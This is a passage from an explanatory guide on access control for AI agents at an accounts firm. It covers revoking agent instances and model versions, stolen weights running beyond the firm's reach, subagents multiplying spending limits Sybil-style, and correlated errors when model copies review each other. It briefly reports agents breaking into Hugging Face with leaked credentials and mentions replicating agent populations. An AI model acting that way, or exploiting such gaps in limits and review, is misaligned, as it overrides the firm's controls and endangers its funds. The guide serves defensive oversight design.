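| Ana | She leaves the firm | Her account and every grant in her name | All work on her behalf |
| An instance | It followed planted text | Its registration, key and tokens | One execution, and its subagents if necessary |
| A deployment | Its instructions are faulty | Its directory entry | The accounts agent, for all 40 employees |
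| A model version | Tests reveal a dangerous flaw | The list of approved weights | Every deployment that uses those weights |

Revoking 117's tokens isn't enough, because SPIRE would keep renewing its certificate and 117 could request new tokens. The administrator has to stop the process or delete its registration entry. Deleting an entry that several instances share affects them all.

If the firm removes a model version from the approved list, new processes that use that version fail attestation. Instances already running still have the old weights in memory and may hold valid credentials, so the administrator has to stop them too. A firm that rents its model would change the setting that selects the version, and its provider could withdraw that version altogether. Ana's permissions don't need to change, because she can use them herself or through an approved model.

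### Copies on somebody else's machines

Suppose the firm runs the model weights itself and a thief copies them to a server in another country. The stolen copy fails the firm's attestation, and if the thief also took a refresh token, the firm can revoke that token. After the last access token expires, the invoice and payment systems refuse the stolen copy.

The copy keeps running, however, and access management can't stop it. The thief can give it accounts at other services or connect it to public websites. It might also find credentials leaked by somebody else, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. The services it uses can't tell from an ordinary request that it comes from stolen weights.

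Disabling Ana's account doesn't stop her from working somewhere else either. Only someone who controls the machine can stop the copy from running. The firm could ask the hosting company to shut down the server or seek a court order, but these aren't IAM measures, and both may fail if the thief owns the hardware.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an organisation's control weakens as agents leave its own systems. An organisation can act alone within its own systems. Where several organisations share an environment, it depends on agreed rules, such as the payment company's promise to act on a signal. No central authority governs agents on the open internet. The report includes populations of replicating agents among the failures that concern AI safety researchers.

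When anyone may download a model's weights, people can hold copies without stealing them and keep running a version after the firm stops using it. If a thief takes weights that the firm trained on its suppliers' invoices, the thief might also be able to extract some of that data, and revoking access could not get it back.

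## Setting limits and approvals for agents that share weights

Other rules limit the harm an instance can do while it still has access, and several of them work by counting identities. Separation of duties divides a risky job between people, so the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details can't also pay that supplier. Two-person approval requires a second clerk to confirm a large payment. A quota caps how many requests an account may make in an hour, and a spending limit caps how much it may pay.

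Quotas and spending limits depend on a second account being hard to get. This is usually true for a person, because the firm would have to hire somebody. Separation of duties and two-person approval also depend on the second account belonging to someone who judges independently. Ana's main instance gets five more identities for every task, and all of them run on the same weights.

### Five subagents with one limit

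So far, Ana's €5,000 limit has applied to each payment. Suppose the firm also limits her daily total to €5,000. If each subagent inherits the daily limit and the payment system keeps a separate total for each, the 5 subagents on one task can pay €25,000 between them. Her 10 daily tasks start 50 subagents, which could pay €250,000 without any of them exceeding its own limit.

Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because it only stops each subagent from getting more authority than its parent. A restriction such as "up to €5,000" is fixed text in a token. The payment system can check each request against it, but the text doesn't change after a payment, so even one subagent could pay €5,000 twice unless something outside the token keeps a running total.

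The firm could have the payment system keep one shared counter under Ana's name. The system has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, if five subagents each request €3,000 at the same moment, it could check all five requests before recording any of them and approve €15,000. If it checks and reserves one request at a time, it approves only the first.

Muruaga's gateway updates budgets before each action, and a subagent starts with at least as much recorded spending as its parent. That condition alone wouldn't cap Ana's total spending. If 117 had spent €1,000 before it started five subagents, each could start from €1,000 and spend another €4,000, bringing the total to €21,000. The counter therefore has to cover all of Ana's instances, including those that share a parent.

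Alternatively, the platform could divide the budget in advance, giving some subagents €1,000 each and the other 117 nothing. The payment system would still need a running total for each share, or tokens that work for only one payment, but it wouldn't need to combine the totals.

Suppose the five subagents have invoices for €1,400, €1,200, €900, €600 and €300, which add up to €4,400.

| | Shared counter | Budget divided equally |
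|---|---|---|
| The five invoices | All go through | Only the three below €1,000 go through |
| What each payment requires | Access to the common total | Access to that subagent's own total |
| Most that one faulty subagent can spend | Whatever remains of the €5,000 | €1,000 |
| After a subagent crashes | The others can use the remaining money | Its share is locked until the platform reclaims it |

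The platform could set the shares according to the invoice amounts, but then a false amount on one invoice could tie up most of the budget. A shared counter is better for Ana's payments because they all go through one payment system. The firm can add a lower cap for each subagent to limit the damage from a single fault. A divided budget makes more sense when subagents spend at several outside services that have no common counter, such as providers that charge per search.

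### The Sybil attack

The operator of an outside service may not know that five subagents belong to the same agent. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), described the general problem for networks of computers that store data or do work for one another. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several computers in case one is hostile. If one attacker poses as many members, all the copies may end up on the attacker's machine. Douceur argues that a large network can't realistically prevent this without a trusted authority that certifies each member's identity.

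If the network tests newcomers, for example by making each one solve a computing puzzle, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as ten members. The network also has to test everyone at once, because otherwise the attacker can use the same computer for one identity after another. With subagents that last a minute each, one machine could present 60 identities in an hour. If accepted members can vouch for new ones, an attacker who controls enough accepted identities can vouch for any number of others.

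The accounts firm has the trusted authority that these networks lack. Its authorization server records which instances work for Ana, so the payment system can apply her limit to all of them together. A supplier's website has no such record. If it allows 100 requests an hour per account, five accounts would get 500 in total. If the agent's requests carry the firm's signature, the website can apply the quota to the whole firm instead.

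Douceur also warns about systems that implicitly depend on an authority, because an unrelated change can undermine them. For instance, a quota for each network address works only while each customer has few addresses. It would stop working if the firm's cloud platform began giving every container its own address.

### When one instance approves another's work

Separation of duties protects a firm because a dishonest clerk needs a second person's help to commit fraud, and because the second person may notice an honest mistake.

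Dividing permissions still helps when both clerks are instances of the same model, because a subagent that can only read invoices can't pay them, whatever weights it runs on. But the payment system shouldn't count instances 117 and 118 as two approvers, because both act for Ana. It can compare the "sub" claims in their tokens and require that they identify two different people.

That test isn't quite enough. If Ben's instance, 131, approved Ana's payment, the two tokens would name different people, but Ben might never have seen the payment. A two-person rule should therefore require Ben himself to confirm. His screen should show the invoice and the supplier's record, because if he and Ana both relied on a summary from the same agent, one mistake could mislead them both.

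Ben can't carefully check every small payment, so the firm may still want a second instance to review the first one's work. The more often both instances miss the same error, the less this review helps.

### How often two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a bad invoice with probability 0.1. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If their misses have correlation ρ, the probability is:

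```
P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9
             = 0.01 + 0.09ρ
```

A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss provides no information about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both reviewers miss exactly the same invoices. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula, which also covers reviewers with different error rates.

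| Correlation ρ | Probability that both miss | Missed by both, out of 1,000 bad invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 0.064 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 91 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 100 |

One reviewer alone would miss 100 of the 1,000. An independent second reviewer would catch 90 of those, but one whose errors had a 0.6 correlation with the first reviewer's would catch only 36.

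Instances' misses can be correlated even if the instances don't communicate, because the same invoices are hard for all of them. Suppose 156 of the 1,000 invoices are tricky, and an instance has a 64% chance of missing a tricky invoice each time it reads one. Instances never miss the others. One instance misses about 100 invoices, and two instances working separately miss about 64 of the same invoices.

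### Measured correlations

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models on another set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

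This study covers different models, not copies of one. Its agreement rates also can't be used as ρ in the formula, because they describe only the cases where both models were wrong. A reviewer deciding on a bad invoice can be wrong only by approving it, so two mistaken reviewers would always agree.

Later studies measured the correlation itself:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.
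- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports errors in 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.
- Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, had sixteen models predict the results of 961 survey questions.
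- Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 open-weight models.

| Study | Pairs compared | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Different models | 0.39 on average, on the main dataset |
| Hossain and colleagues | Different models | 0.56 on average |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Different models | 0.74 to 0.82 |
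| Bang and colleagues | GPT and Claude models of similar strength | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different models | 0.59 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Copies of one model | 0.91 |

Only the first two studies count right and wrong answers, as the formula requires. The other three measure the size and direction of numerical errors, so their figures are a rougher guide to how often two reviewers would approve the same bad invoice.

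The test by Hossain and colleagues is closest to the example. Their three models were right 91% to 93% of the time. When one was wrong, a second was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times its usual error rate. Using different companies' models didn't make the errors independent. In a larger comparison that included three Gemini models, errors correlated at 0.42 on average for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

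Most of the direct evidence on copies comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič. Averaging the estimates of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. They calculated that the reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the copies' errors had cancelled out. Letting copies see one another's answers and revise their own brought the answers much closer together but left the shared error almost unchanged. But the models were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, which might have caught some of these errors.

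In a similar result with current models, Bang and colleagues found that averaging two runs of one model made its predictions only 1% to 3% more valuable, measured by how many survey respondents they could replace. The two best models' predictions were also much closer to each other than to the true results. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

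People aren't fully independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If two clerks' misses had a correlation of 0.2, they would both miss 28 of the 1,000 bad invoices, compared with 10 for independent reviewers and 91 at a correlation of 0.9. The accounts firm can't get its own rate from these numbers, because no study in the table tested invoice approval, but they do make it unsafe to assume that two copies would both miss a bad invoice at a rate of only 0.01.

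### Making the copies less alike

Instances with identical weights can still give different answers. A reviewing instance may be less likely to repeat the first instance's mistake if the firm gives it different instructions, information or tools.

The evidence that giving agents different instructions helps is mixed. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), agents voted on answers to school maths and science questions, and those given different personas were 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points more accurate than those given the same one. Some pairs of differing agents did as well as 16 identical agents, but the agents in a pair could differ in model as well as prompt. The persona test also drew on three small models, so it doesn't isolate what different instructions do for copies of one model.

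*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested copies of a single model on 50 olympiad maths problems. Eight copies with the same prompt solved an average of 39.3 by majority vote. Copies split evenly among four strategies solved 38, and two milder mixes each solved 40. These differences are within the usual variation between runs, so the test does not clearly show that mixing strategies helps. The alternative strategies were also less accurate on their own, which could cancel out any gain from more varied errors.

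Fortuna and Bertalanič had a somewhat better result when they gave each agent a different method for breaking down a problem. The agent team's error fell by 4.6%, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of prompts they tested.

Using a different model for the review is a bigger change, but the benefit can still be small. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open-weight models on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, against 9.8%), and with a second type of classifier it was slightly higher (8.9%, against 8.4%).

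A reviewer's accuracy matters as well as its independence. If both reviewers in the invoice example missed 5% of errors instead of 10%, the probability that both would miss a given error would fall from 0.064 to 0.031 at the same correlation of 0.6. A weak model whose errors differ from a strong model's may therefore add little. Hossain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixture of 11 strong and weak models.

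New information seems more promising than more models. Bang and colleagues found the best model's predictions for a weekly poll equivalent to asking about 31 people. Adding twelve other models raised this to 33, while showing the best model real answers to half the poll's questions raised it to about 50. The answers improved accuracy but didn't make the models much less alike. When all thirteen saw the same answers, adding a second model still improved on the better of the two by a median of only 3%.

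At the accounts firm, the second reviewer should get evidence that the first one didn't use. If 117 approves an invoice after reading 118's report, another instance that reads the same report is likely to accept the same false account number. The second reviewer would be more likely to catch the error if it compared the invoice with the order and the supplier's record, without seeing 117's conclusion. The payment system's check of the account number doesn't use a model, so errors that the instances share can't affect it.

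The firm can measure how much the reviewers' errors still overlap before it relies on an instance as a reviewer. It could give both reviewers the same 200 invoices with known errors and record which ones each misses. If each misses 10%, both would miss about 2 of the same invoices if their misses were independent, and about 13 if their misses had a correlation of 0.6. The test should include the errors the firm most wants to catch, such as changed bank details, and the firm should repeat it when the model or its instructions change.
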